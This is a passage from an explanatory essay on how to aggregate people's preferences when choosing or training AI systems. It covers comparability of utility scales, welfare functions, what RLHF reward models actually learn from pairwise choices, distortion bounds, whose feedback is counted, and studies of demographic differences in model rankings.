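| Multiply the 10 people's scores by ten | C | B | B |
| Add 20 to the 10 people's scores | A | B | B |
| Add 20 to everyone's scores | A | A | C |

Multiplying the smallest group's scores by ten turns 2, 3 and 6 into 20, 30 and 60. The averages become 8.6 for A, 9.3 for B and 10.5 for C, so a tenth of the population now determines the result. Ranking by the minimum puts B first, because the 10 people in that group now appear best off under every system and their preference for C no longer counts. The Nash scores all rise by 26 percent, so B still ranks first.

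Rescaling one person's utility doesn't change which outcome has the largest product of utilities. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) treats two people's utilities as the sides of a rectangle and their product as its area. Stretching one side of every rectangle by the same factor multiplies all the areas by that factor, so the largest rectangle stays the largest.

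Adding 20 to everyone's scores shrinks all proportional differences, so Nash welfare behaves more like the average. For the 60, moving from A to B now lowers utility by 7 percent instead of 22 percent. Nash welfare becomes 26.65 for A and 26.57 for B, so A ranks higher.

Ding and colleagues had to choose where to put zero. They add 0.5 to every utility before applying a power mean, and in one setting their exponent is −5. With that exponent, if one person has a utility of 0.6 and another has 0.9, adding 0.5 reduces the weight on a small gain for the first person from about 11 times the weight on the same gain for the second to about 4 times. The original zero isn't a natural one either. A model that always gives even odds has an error of 0.25, so a person has a utility of 0.75 even when the model has no information about them.

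### Why better comparisons still limit the choice

Blackorby and Bossert report a surprising 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers that limits the choice of function even when both levels and units of welfare can be compared. With at least three people, requiring strong Pareto, equal treatment, separability and a minimal concern for equity leaves only leximin and rules that follow the sum except perhaps when sums are equal. This rules out Nash welfare and everything else between the average and the minimum.

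If the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, we cannot become more concerned about inequality as it grows, because we have no way to tell whether a gap is large or small. Roberts shows this with an example of two people. Suppose we judge that utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Doubling every distance from 10 changes only the zero and the unit, so we must also judge that 10 and 10 are as good as 6 and 18.

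A common zero removes this restriction and makes power means possible. But power means require ratios of utility to be meaningful, and Roberts observes that the claim that one person is three times as well off as another is harder to understand than the claim that one is better off. If utilities can also be negative, Blackorby and Bossert's version of the result allows only exponents above 0, with a separate weight for utilities below zero, which excludes Nash welfare.

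A less familiar family, the Kolm-Pollak functions, doesn't need a zero but does need a fixed unit:

W = −(e^(−γu₁) + e^(−γu₂) + … + e^(−γuₙ))

A larger γ means more inequality aversion. In the three-system example, this function ranks A first when γ is 0.05, B when it is 0.5 and C when it is 2. Adding 20 to everyone's scores doesn't change the ranking. But if we reported the same scores out of 100 instead of 10, keeping γ at 0.05 would have the same effect as raising it to 0.5 on the original scale, and B would rank first instead of A.

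### Putting everyone on the same scale

The most common remedy is to give everyone the same rating scale. This assumes that people use it the same way, so that "Perfect" means the same level of welfare for everybody. Kirk and colleagues accept that their slider ratings are less comparable between people than rankings would be. Averaging the ratings gives more influence to people who use the whole slider than to people who stay near the middle. The moral assumption is that people who report larger differences should count for more. That is reasonable if the systems affect them more, but not if they are just less cautious about extreme ratings.

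Another option is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst system gets 0 and their best gets 1. Economists call the sum of these scores *relative utilitarianism*.

| Rescaled scores | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30 people | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 people | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.200 |

B now beats A. None of the changes of scale in the earlier table would affect this result, but removing C would. C is the worst system for the 60, so without it their score for B falls from 0.5 to 0. A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although C was never close to winning and nobody's view of A or B has changed. Rescaling also works badly with Nash welfare, because any system that is somebody's worst gets a score of zero, and in a large population that could easily be every system.

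The moral assumption here is that the choice matters equally to everyone, so a person who hardly notices the difference between the systems counts as much as one whose job depends on it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to this sort of comparison in 1995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a modest person who is happy with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. Treating their best options as equally good may be unfair to the modest person.

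A developer could use money as an outside measure by asking how much each person would pay to use a system, instead of asking for a rating. People's answers would share a unit if an extra dollar added the same amount to everyone's utility. Adding them up assumes this holds for rich and poor people alike, so people with more money to spend would usually have more influence. Caradonna and Raines report that Samuelson called adding up such measures a "perversion". In their example, two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but their ranking reverses when one adds up money measures instead of utilities with a common unit.

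Caradonna and Raines look for a change to the situation that raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start. Such a change could act as a common unit without being a real commodity. Some sets of scores have no common unit, as when two people have the same preferences but one person's scores are the squares of the other's. For preferences between gambles, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare all add up utilities in a common unit, but each uses a different unit. Nash welfare counts as a sum because ranking by the product of utilities is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms. The theory can rule out some scores as incomparable, but where several units are possible, choosing between them takes a further economic or moral judgement. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that people with the same score feel equally satisfied.

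### Measuring gains over a baseline

A third remedy is to count only how much a system improves on what people had before. Endriss's reason is that if people started at very different levels, their later levels may be a poor measure of what the decision did for them. Suppose again that the three groups would have utilities of 6, 5 and 2 with no system.

| Gain over having no system | System A | System B | System C |
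|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 30 people | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 people | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A still has the highest average, because subtracting a fixed amount from each person's scores cannot change how the systems rank by average. B now has the highest minimum, because it is the only system under which everyone gains. Nash welfare is defined only for B, because A and C each give somebody a negative gain.

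Using gains assumes that starting badly off gives people no special claim to help, so a one-point gain for somebody at 2 counts as much as a one-point gain for somebody at 6. Using gains also leaves the unit problem unsolved, because multiplying one group's scores by ten multiplies its gains by ten.

The choice of baseline alone can determine which system ranks first. If the baseline is a system already in use, everyone's gain from that system is zero. Any replacement that makes somebody worse off has a negative minimum gain, so it always ranks below the existing system when systems are scored by the minimum. None of A, B and C is a Pareto improvement on another, so whichever the developer had released first would rank first by this measure.

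If only the baseline is meaningful, a developer can still count how many people each system leaves worse off, which again favours B. This *head-count rule* needs only a yes-or-no answer from each person, but it counts a slight loss the same as a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as less convincing than the minimum or the sum.

### When rough comparisons are enough

Sen's example of Nero suggests a way to use approximate comparisons. Suppose a developer wants to maximise total welfare and believes that a point on one person's scale is worth between half and twice as much as a point on anyone else's. C would have higher total welfare than A only if gained points were worth more than about 3.4 times as much as lost ones, and higher than B only if they were worth more than six times as much. Both ratios exceed two, so the developer can reject C without knowing exactly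 how people's scales compare.

The choice between A and B is less secure, because B needs a factor of only 1.2 to overtake A. Sen would leave the two unranked. Roberts describes an alternative in which the developer estimates how likely each possible comparison is and chooses the system with the highest expected total. If the developer expects a point to be worth the same to everyone on average, this method chooses A. It produces a complete ranking, but that ranking depends on an estimate of how welfare compares between people.

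## Can welfare be inferred from choices between two answers?

Even if we agreed on how to compare utilities between people, we would still have to measure them, and developers usually have only pairwise preference data. Enough choices from one person can reveal how strongly they feel, because under the Bradley-Terry model a person picks the higher-utility answer more consistently when the gap is larger. But the data usually comes from many anonymous people, often with only one choice from each, and pooling these choices mixes strong preferences with weak ones.

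### Two populations that make the same choices

Suppose two populations of three people compare answers X and Y. Answer Y gives everybody a utility of 5.

| | Utility of X for each person | Average utility of X | Chance that each person picks X | Overall share for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 5.2, 5.2, 5.2 | 5.20 | 55%, 55%, 55% | 55% |
| Population 2 | 6.5, 6.5, 0.4 | 4.47 | 82%, 82%, 1% | 55% |

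X has the higher average utility in the first population, and Y has it in the second. But X wins 55 percent of comparisons in both populations, so even with millions of pooled choices we would not know which answer serves people better.

The problem arises because the Bradley-Terry curve is steep near the middle and almost flat at the ends. The third person in population 2 picks Y 99 percent of the time. If they disliked X twice as much, X's overall share would fall by only about a third of a percentage point. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem occurs with any curve that isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the overall share would depend only on the average difference in utility. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences, so pooled choices are a better guide when nobody strongly prefers either answer.

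*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that standard RLHF therefore cannot be relied on to find the policy with the highest average utility. Nor can direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises another ambiguity in an even split, which could reflect either lasting differences between people or ties hidden by a forced choice.

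### What a reward model learns instead

Even if the reward model can't recover average utility, in the ideal case its scores rank answers by Borda score, the chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

Let r(y) be the score of answer y, and let σ(d) be the Bradley-Terry chance of preferring an answer whose score is higher by d. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives

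average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where P(y beats z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and z is a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is y's Borda score. The right side rises with r(y), and it is the same function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r.

The equation requires the model to match each answer's overall share of wins, but not the result of each contest. The records from the three-system example, where people always choose the answer with the higher utility, show the difference.

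| Contest | Share in the records | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

A's average share is 60 percent in both columns and B's is 65 percent, although no single contest matches.

B ranks first although A has the higher average utility, 6.80 to 6.60. The gap could be much larger and B would still rank first. Suppose the 60 people valued A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0. They would still rank the answers in the same order, so the records would be the same, but B's average utility would be 3.0, against 7.4 for A.

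Random mistakes can help because people make fewer of them when they care more, so the error rate gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the original utilities, A's Borda score would be 62.1 percent and B's 61.4 percent, so A would win.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that are acceptable to many people over answers with narrower, stronger support. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Borda scores also depend on which other answers are in the pool. If we add two paraphrases of B to the records and people split evenly between the three versions, each version's score falls from 65 to 57.5 percent because it is now also compared with its own copies. A stays at 60 percent and takes the lead, although nobody's preferences have changed. This could easily happen in real data,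 because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble others, but someone must choose how to measure resemblance.

A real reward model's scores also cannot vary independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

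Aouad and colleagues explain the bias in terms of people instead of votes. They show that, when differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the people who feel most strongly get the least weight. If someone picks one answer over another 73 percent of the time, the variance of that choice is 0.20, but if they pick it 99 percent of the time, the variance is 0.01.

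In the simplest example, 70 percent of people gain 1 point of utility from a new answer and the other 30 percent lose 10 points, so average utility falls by 2.3 points. But the new answer still wins 51 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. The reward model would still score it higher if the loss were 1,000 points.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. They define the *distortion* of a training method as

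the largest value, over all possible populations, of (highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the method)

A method with a distortion of 1 always reaches the best possible average, while one with a distortion of 2 might reach only half of it.

The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. A higher β means that people more reliably prefer the answer with higher utility. At β = 4.60, someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst would choose the worst about 1% of the time.

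Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about β/2 when β is large. This is the ratio between the steepest slope of the choice curve and its average slope. At β = 4.60, the steepest slope is 1.15 and the average slope from 0 to 1 is 0.49, so the ratio is 2.34.

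An example with 1,000 people shows where this number comes from. Suppose there are many answers, and 23 people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. The other 977 get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the rest. At β = 4.60, every contest comes out almost exactly even, so nobody can tell from the records which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for every other answer. This population is unusual, since even the best answer is useless to nearly everyone, and real populations may lose much less.

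One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It treats training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt and people's predicted preferences determine the winner, so it doesn't need a single score for each answer. The goal is a model that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium of this game and has no direct connection to Nash welfare, because it doesn't multiply people's utilities.

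On the records from the three-system example, Nash learning always gives answer A, which beats both B and C. If the majority preferences formed a circle, with each answer beating one of the others, it would choose among the three at random. Nash learning doesn't always choose the best answer. If A's utility for the 60 people were only 7.1, the records would be the same and Nash learning would still choose A, even though A's average utility would be 5.66 and B's would be 6.60.

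The guarantee holds because the trained model wins at least half of its contests against every other model, including the one with the highest average utility. The slope of the choice curve stays within known limits, so a model whose average utility was too far below the best model's could not win half of its contests against that model. The largest shortfall consistent with an even contest is the ratio of the two slope limits.

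RLHF has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. The table compares the two methods when there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the original. RLHF's worst case is higher than the figure for Nash learning, but no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Chance of choosing the worst possible answer over the best | β | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit on RLHF's distortion |
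|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More decisive users make the guarantees worse for both methods, because choices that are nearly certain carry less information about strength.

In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, so Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model that is equally close to the original. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under this constraint, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

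Following their construction, suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, P, Q and R. Almost everyone gets a utility of 1 from R, 0.1 from P and 0 from Q, but 2 people in 10,000 get 1 from Q and 0 from the others. Annotators nearly always compare either P or Q with R, and R nearly always wins. Q beats R 2.5 times in 10,000 and P beats R 2.2 times, so the reward model scores Q above P. If the original model hardly ever gives R, and training has to keep it that way, the choice is effectively between P and Q. RLHF chooses Q, whose average utility of 0.0002 is 1/500 of the 0.1 that P would have given.

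This example depends on annotators comparing answers very different from those the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers match the model's usual ones. If developers don't draw the two answers in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper more favorable to RLHF, by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

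At β = 4.60, Nash learning guarantees at least 43 percent of the best achievable average utility across all users, but a particular user could still get nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for separate groups. The bounds on average utility also describe the worst case, so they do not show that a model trained with RLHF serves people worse than one trained with Nash learning.

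The same results apply to choosing between existing systems. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry fit to their choices ranks the models. According to Gölz and colleagues, the top-ranked model's average utility could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β. The leaderboard also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and with some uneven pairings, this factor has no upper limit.

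### Why one comparison per person hides inequality

Average welfare is the easiest case because it ignores how utility is spread across people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have an average of 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare (a geometric mean of 2 against 1.73) and a higher minimum (2 against 1).

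Half of the people choose the second answer with a probability of 73 percent and the other half with a probability of 27 percent, so it wins half the time overall. It would also win half the time if it gave everyone a utility of 2, the same as the first answer, because everyone would be indifferent. Nash welfare and the minimum should rank the first answer higher in the original case and score the two answers equally when everyone is indifferent. But if each person makes only one anonymous choice, the records can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

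A second choice from the same person distinguishes indifferent people from a divided population. If each person's two choices were independent, indifferent people would pick the same answer both times in 50 percent of cases, and the divided population would do so in 61 percent. In reality, people would remember their first choice, so it is better to ask about two different pairs of answers where the choice depends on the same quality, such as brevity.

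Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this idea into a general result. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, such as a language model's internal representation of the text. Each person has a matching list of weights, their "type", and their utility is the sum of the answer's numbers multiplied by these weights. The main results rest on four assumptions:

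- Utility really is a weighted sum of this kind.
- Every person's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more than anyone else overall.
- The researchers can produce pairs of answers that differ in any direction, for example by being warmer and less detailed.
- People always choose the answer with the higher utility. (The paper reports that the results for several comparisons per person extend to random choices, including Bradley-Terry ones.)

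Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. Researchers ask each person to choose between two answers that differ along a random direction, and record the choice. If we average one person's choices over all directions, the result points exactly along that person's type. Averaging over the population therefore gives the average type, which determines the average utility of every answer.

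This doesn't contradict the example of X and Y, because the second assumption makes everyone's preferences equally strong overall. Like rescaling everyone's scores to the same range, this fixes each person's weight by assumption. If some users have far more at stake than others, the method will give them too little weight.

One comparison per person still can't reveal how preferences are spread across the population. Suppose half the population wants warmer answers and the other half wants colder ones, with equal strength. Every question then splits the population evenly, just as it would if half wanted longer answers and half wanted shorter ones. A neutral tone would suit the first population but do nothing for the second. Two comparisons per person show how often one person makes both of two given choices. Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the whole distribution of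 types, so a developer could in principle calculate any welfare function from it. Nash welfare would still need a scale on which all utilities are positive.

Researchers can also infer welfare from a single graded comparison, in which people report whether they strongly prefer the first answer, meaning that its utility exceeds the second's by more than some threshold. Almost any threshold works, but it has to be the same for everyone, and the researchers have to control how far apart the two answers are. Many datasets already record strength of preference, but two annotators may not mean the same thing by "strongly".

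Another option is to ask people to choose the best of three answers. The winner beats both of the others, so each choice contains two comparisons by the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, in one model with its own structural conditions, the distribution of preferences can be almost completely recovered from such choices. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also point to three-way feedback as a way to address hidden differences between people.

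Extra comparisons from each person help only if the training method links that person's choices. Developers often discard annotators' identities, which makes this impossible. Gölz and colleagues show that standard RLHF and Nash learning cannot guarantee lower distortion than the minimum achievable with one comparison per person, however many comparisons each person makes.

### Recovering the average from anonymous choices

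Two other remedies aim only at average utility and work with one choice per person. One is the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues, which changes how the reward model is trained. Instead of fitting the probability of each choice, as standard training does, it counts only whether the person chose the answer with the higher score, regardless of the size of the score difference.

This gives the right order if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. If two answers have the same average utility, these differences cancel and each answer wins half the time. If one has a higher average, it wins more than half the time, so it is also the majority's choice. The common practice of reducing votes to the majority's choice would then be harmless.

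Symmetry, a convenient assumption in many economic models of choice, fails in the cases that cause the most concern. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of people gain 1 point and 30 percent lose 10, the new answer wins 51 percent of comparisons, and the sign estimator would choose it too. When a small group has a lot to lose, the distribution is lopsided, and no method based on majorities can measure the size of the group's loss.

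The estimator may still improve on standard practice. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without requiring symmetry. It reduced the share of comparisons on which the reward model disagreed with the population's average preference from 12 to 8 percent. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still a large error. The method also needs a lot of data. When utilities are weighted sums, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

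The other remedy is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for one answer or the other and decides when the balance reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in utility between the answers, the faster the evidence builds and the sooner the person decides.

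Response times can distinguish between strong preferences that produce nearly identical choices. With a threshold of 1, somebody with a utility difference of 3 picks the better answer 99.8 percent of the time. Doubling the difference to 6 barely raises that share but halves the average time to decide. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, multiply it by +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and average the results. They prove that this recovers the average utility difference whatever the mix of preferences, even from one choice per anonymous person. They estimate the threshold from the same data.

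The main condition is that everyone has the same threshold. Without it, a cautious person with strong preferences could look like a hasty person with weak ones. The basic model also omits the time people need to take in the options, which could be most of the response time when they are reading two long answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. They tested the method on synthetic data and on a set of choices between rewards at different times. It did as well as a version given the true threshold, while the method that used only choices stopped improving with more data. Neither test involved answers from a language model, and the standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

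## Whose scores are counted?

Methods that recover average utility from choices recover it only for the people who made the choices. A developer still has to decide whether those are the right people and how much each should count.

In the three-system example, A's average is only 0.2 points higher than B's. If the largest group shrank from 60 percent of the population to less than 56 percent, and the middle group grew by the same amount, B would have the higher average, even though each group's ratings would stay the same.

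A survey can easily be wrong by that much. If a developer surveyed 100 random users from a large population with the same three groups, B would come out ahead about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 users, that falls to about 0.3 percent.

A larger sample doesn't correct the averages if some groups are less likely to answer than others. If people from the three groups answered in the proportions 50, 40 and 10, the averages would be close to 6.3 for A and 6.6 for B in any large survey. A developer who knows the true proportions can correct this by counting each answer from the largest group 1.2 times and each answer from the middle group 0.75 times, which brings A's average back to 6.8. Statisticians call this *post-stratification*. It corrects only for characteristics that the developer has recorded, and it assumes that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group.

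The minimum depends on which groups the survey reaches, but not on their sizes. If the survey missed the 10 people in the smallest group, the minimum would be 4 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so B would replace C as the winner.

### People, uses and groups

"Count everyone equally" could mean giving the same weight to each person, each use of the system or each group.

| What has equal weight in the average | System A | System B | System C | Pick |
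|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 6.80 | 6.60 | 5.10 | A |
| Each use, if the 30 use the system twice as often as everyone else | 6.15 | 6.69 | 5.08 | B |
| Each of the three groups | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.33 | B |
| Each of five groups, after splitting the 60 into three groups of 20 | 6.60 | 6.20 | 5.20 | A |

Data from a live product usually give each use equal weight, because every rating or vote is a separate record. This is reasonable if people who use a system more also have more at stake. But some people may use a system less because it serves them badly, and their low scores then have less influence on the average. In their study of slider ratings of language models, Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of a model before averaging across people, so nobody gained influence by rating the same model more often.

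When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which one ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on a leaderboard. After the researchers excluded every contest involving the runner-up, they had to remove 38 votes to change the top model. The choice between nearly tied models makes little difference to average welfare, but the two might still suit quite different people, as A and B do.

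Giving each group equal weight makes each of the 10 people in the smallest group count six times as much as each person in the group of 60. This is defensible if the groups are like parties to an agreement, such as language communities that each have a claim to a usable system. But the result depends on how the groups are defined. For example, splitting the group of 60 into three regional groups would give its members three group scores instead of one, which could make A rank first again.

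### When a group's average hides a badly served person

The three-system example gives everyone in a group the same utility, but utilities usually vary within real groups. Suppose that under C, nine of the 10 people in the smallest group have a utility of 6.5 and the tenth has 1.5. The group's average is still 6. If we take the minimum over group averages, C still scores 5 and ranks first. If we take it over people, C scores 1.5 and ranks last, and B ranks first with a score of 3.

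Averages over broader groups can hide more people with low utility. If a developer merged the 30 and the 10, the merged group would have an average of 6 under B, although ten of its members have a utility of only 3. The minimum over the two group averages would be 3.5 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. B would score highest, and the people the minimum is supposed to protect would not get the system they prefer.

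The arguments for helping the worst-off are about people, so they support taking the minimum over people rather than groups. However, the lowest of several thousand estimated scores may belong to somebody who happened to get two bad answers, whereas errors in individual scores partly cancel out in a group's average. One compromise is to average the scores of the worst-served 5 percent of people. This requires several scores from each person but no group labels.

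Dividing a population into narrower groups hides fewer people but leaves less data about each group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge text from a particular group's point of view, combines at most two characteristics at a time because of this shortage of data. It also warns against using broad demographic categories as proxies for individual views. Telling a model which group to represent improved results for the groups the models' judgements already favoured and worsened them for the rest. The paper concludes that this technique cannot replace recruiting people from the groups concerned. Its evidence comes from three English-language tasks in a single collection of annotations.

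### Users and everyone affected

An AI system can also affect people who never use it, such as those who receive the emails it writes. Among the 100 users, A's total utility is 20 points higher than B's. Counting ten people outside the group could reverse the ranking if each were more than two points better off under B.

Who counts as a user can depend on how good the system is. If the 10 people with a utility of 2 stopped using A, the average utility among its users would rise from 6.80 to 7.33, and the minimum from 2 to 4. A developer comparing A with other systems should therefore score the same people under each, including those who have left.

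When a government uses AI to decide who receives state benefits, claimants are a minority of the public but bear most of the consequences. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 2,449 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide claims, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Participants first read that the AI program would be faster but might wrongly reject more claims. Some answered for themselves, and others tried to predict how the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would answer.

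| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Usual wait for a decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted, on average, for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants scored the AI program than others did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How much others overestimated claimants' scores | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

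The overall averages suggest that the public accepts some loss of accuracy in return for speed. But in all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy in the American study, and all 20 in the British one, claimants were on average less willing than other people to let AI decide. The American sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity, so its average was much closer to the views of non-claimants. With a gap of 5.9 points and 20 percent claimants, the average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' score and 4.7 points above the claimants'.

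Such a gap can change a decision when opinion is almost evenly divided. If non-claimants gave the AI program 52 and claimants gave it 46, the average for the whole population would be 50.8, slightly in favour of AI. Weighting the two groups equally would give 49, slightly in favour of public servants.

The gap is modest compared with the differences between individuals. Answers to one of the British questions had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so whether somebody claims benefits is a poor predictor of their view. The answers are also opinions about a policy and don't measure how it would affect each person. A wrongful rejection could cost a claimant a month's income, while a non-claimant might never notice it. If the scores measured effects on people's lives, claimants could strongly influence the average without any extra weight.

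A developer cannot safely fill in missing scores by asking other people to predict them. In the British study, participants earned three pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI. The researchers found no clear evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they knew claimants or had claimed other benefits themselves. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' scores by 4.8 points in the American study and by 0.9 points in the British one, though the British figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

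The published version, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), adds a third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared about wrongful rejections nearly as much as other people did, but gave speed only about half as much weight. A developer who assumed claimants mainly want faster decisions would therefore have been wrong.

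### When one group picks for everyone

The people who give feedback on a model are often not the people who later use it. To test how much this matters, Kirk and colleagues used the ratings that they had collected in late 2023. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. Instead, they had different groups choose among 21 existing models, then calculated how well each choice served other people:

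1. They drew a random sample of participants from the United States. They did this in seven ways: 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole American sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.
2. Each sample "chose" the model to which it gave the highest average rating.
3. They calculated the chosen model's average rating among all the American participants, and separately among those who were not men, not white or under 45.
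4. They repeated this with new samples to find out how the results varied.

They also ran the experiment with their other measure of welfare, how often people choose a model.

Models chosen using smaller samples were more likely to serve the population badly. Models chosen using a sample from a single group also tended to leave people outside that group worse off. For example, a model chosen using a representative sample of 100 people did better for the whole American population than one chosen using a sample of 100 men, in that it was at least as likely to reach any given level of average welfare.

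More troublingly, models chosen using samples of only white participants appeared to produce higher average welfare across the whole population than models chosen using representative samples of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who judged the sampling method by average welfare alone would have preferred the samples that excluded non-white people.

The three-system example shows one way this can happen. If only the 60 choose, they always pick A, which has the highest average. A random sample of 100 picks B about 18 percent of the time, which lowers the expected average from 6.80 to 6.76 but raises the expected utility of the 30 from 4 to about 4.5, and that of the 10 from 2 to about 2.2. Excluding minorities makes the majority's favourite more likely to win, which raises the expected average when that favourite also has the highest average. Kirk and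 colleagues did not test whether this explains their result.

No model won majority support. The most popular one among American participants had a 45 percent chance of being a person's first choice when shown alongside up to three others. That is a clear lead, since each of four equally good models would win about 25 percent of the time, but people still usually preferred another answer. Some of those people may have liked the leading model better in most conversations, because a preference in one conversation may depend on the topic or on a single poor answer.

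The experiment gave similar results with British participants, and again when the researchers estimated ratings for models a participant had not seen. But each national sample had only about 300 people, too few to represent the country on characteristics the researchers had not measured. The groups also discussed different topics, so a group might have chosen a different model because of its topics rather than its tastes.

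Topics affected model rankings in the wider dataset. Zephyr 7B, a small model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who weights people carefully but accepts whatever topics they raise therefore still leaves part of the weighting to chance.

### How rankings vary by age, ethnicity and politics

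A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), gives a clearer picture of which groups disagree. It used a method called HUMAINE to collect comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then said which was better or declared a tie.

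The researchers used an extended Bradley-Terry model to estimate a baseline score for each language model, with adjustments for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. To get a score for the whole population, they averaged the adjustments using each group's share in census data:

population score = baseline + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

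Dividing by √3 keeps the three combined adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. The formula gives each group influence in proportion to its size, so it is closer to equal weight per person than to equal weight per group.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. The table shows how far a model's rank in a particular group differed, on average, from its overall rank.

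| Groups compared by | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries. A company choosing a model for young Americans would therefore have had reason to choose Magistral Medium over the overall winner. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but age differences may well persist in newer models.

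Changes in rank can exaggerate differences in welfare. Petrova and colleagues found that many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may reflect what people of different ages talk about.

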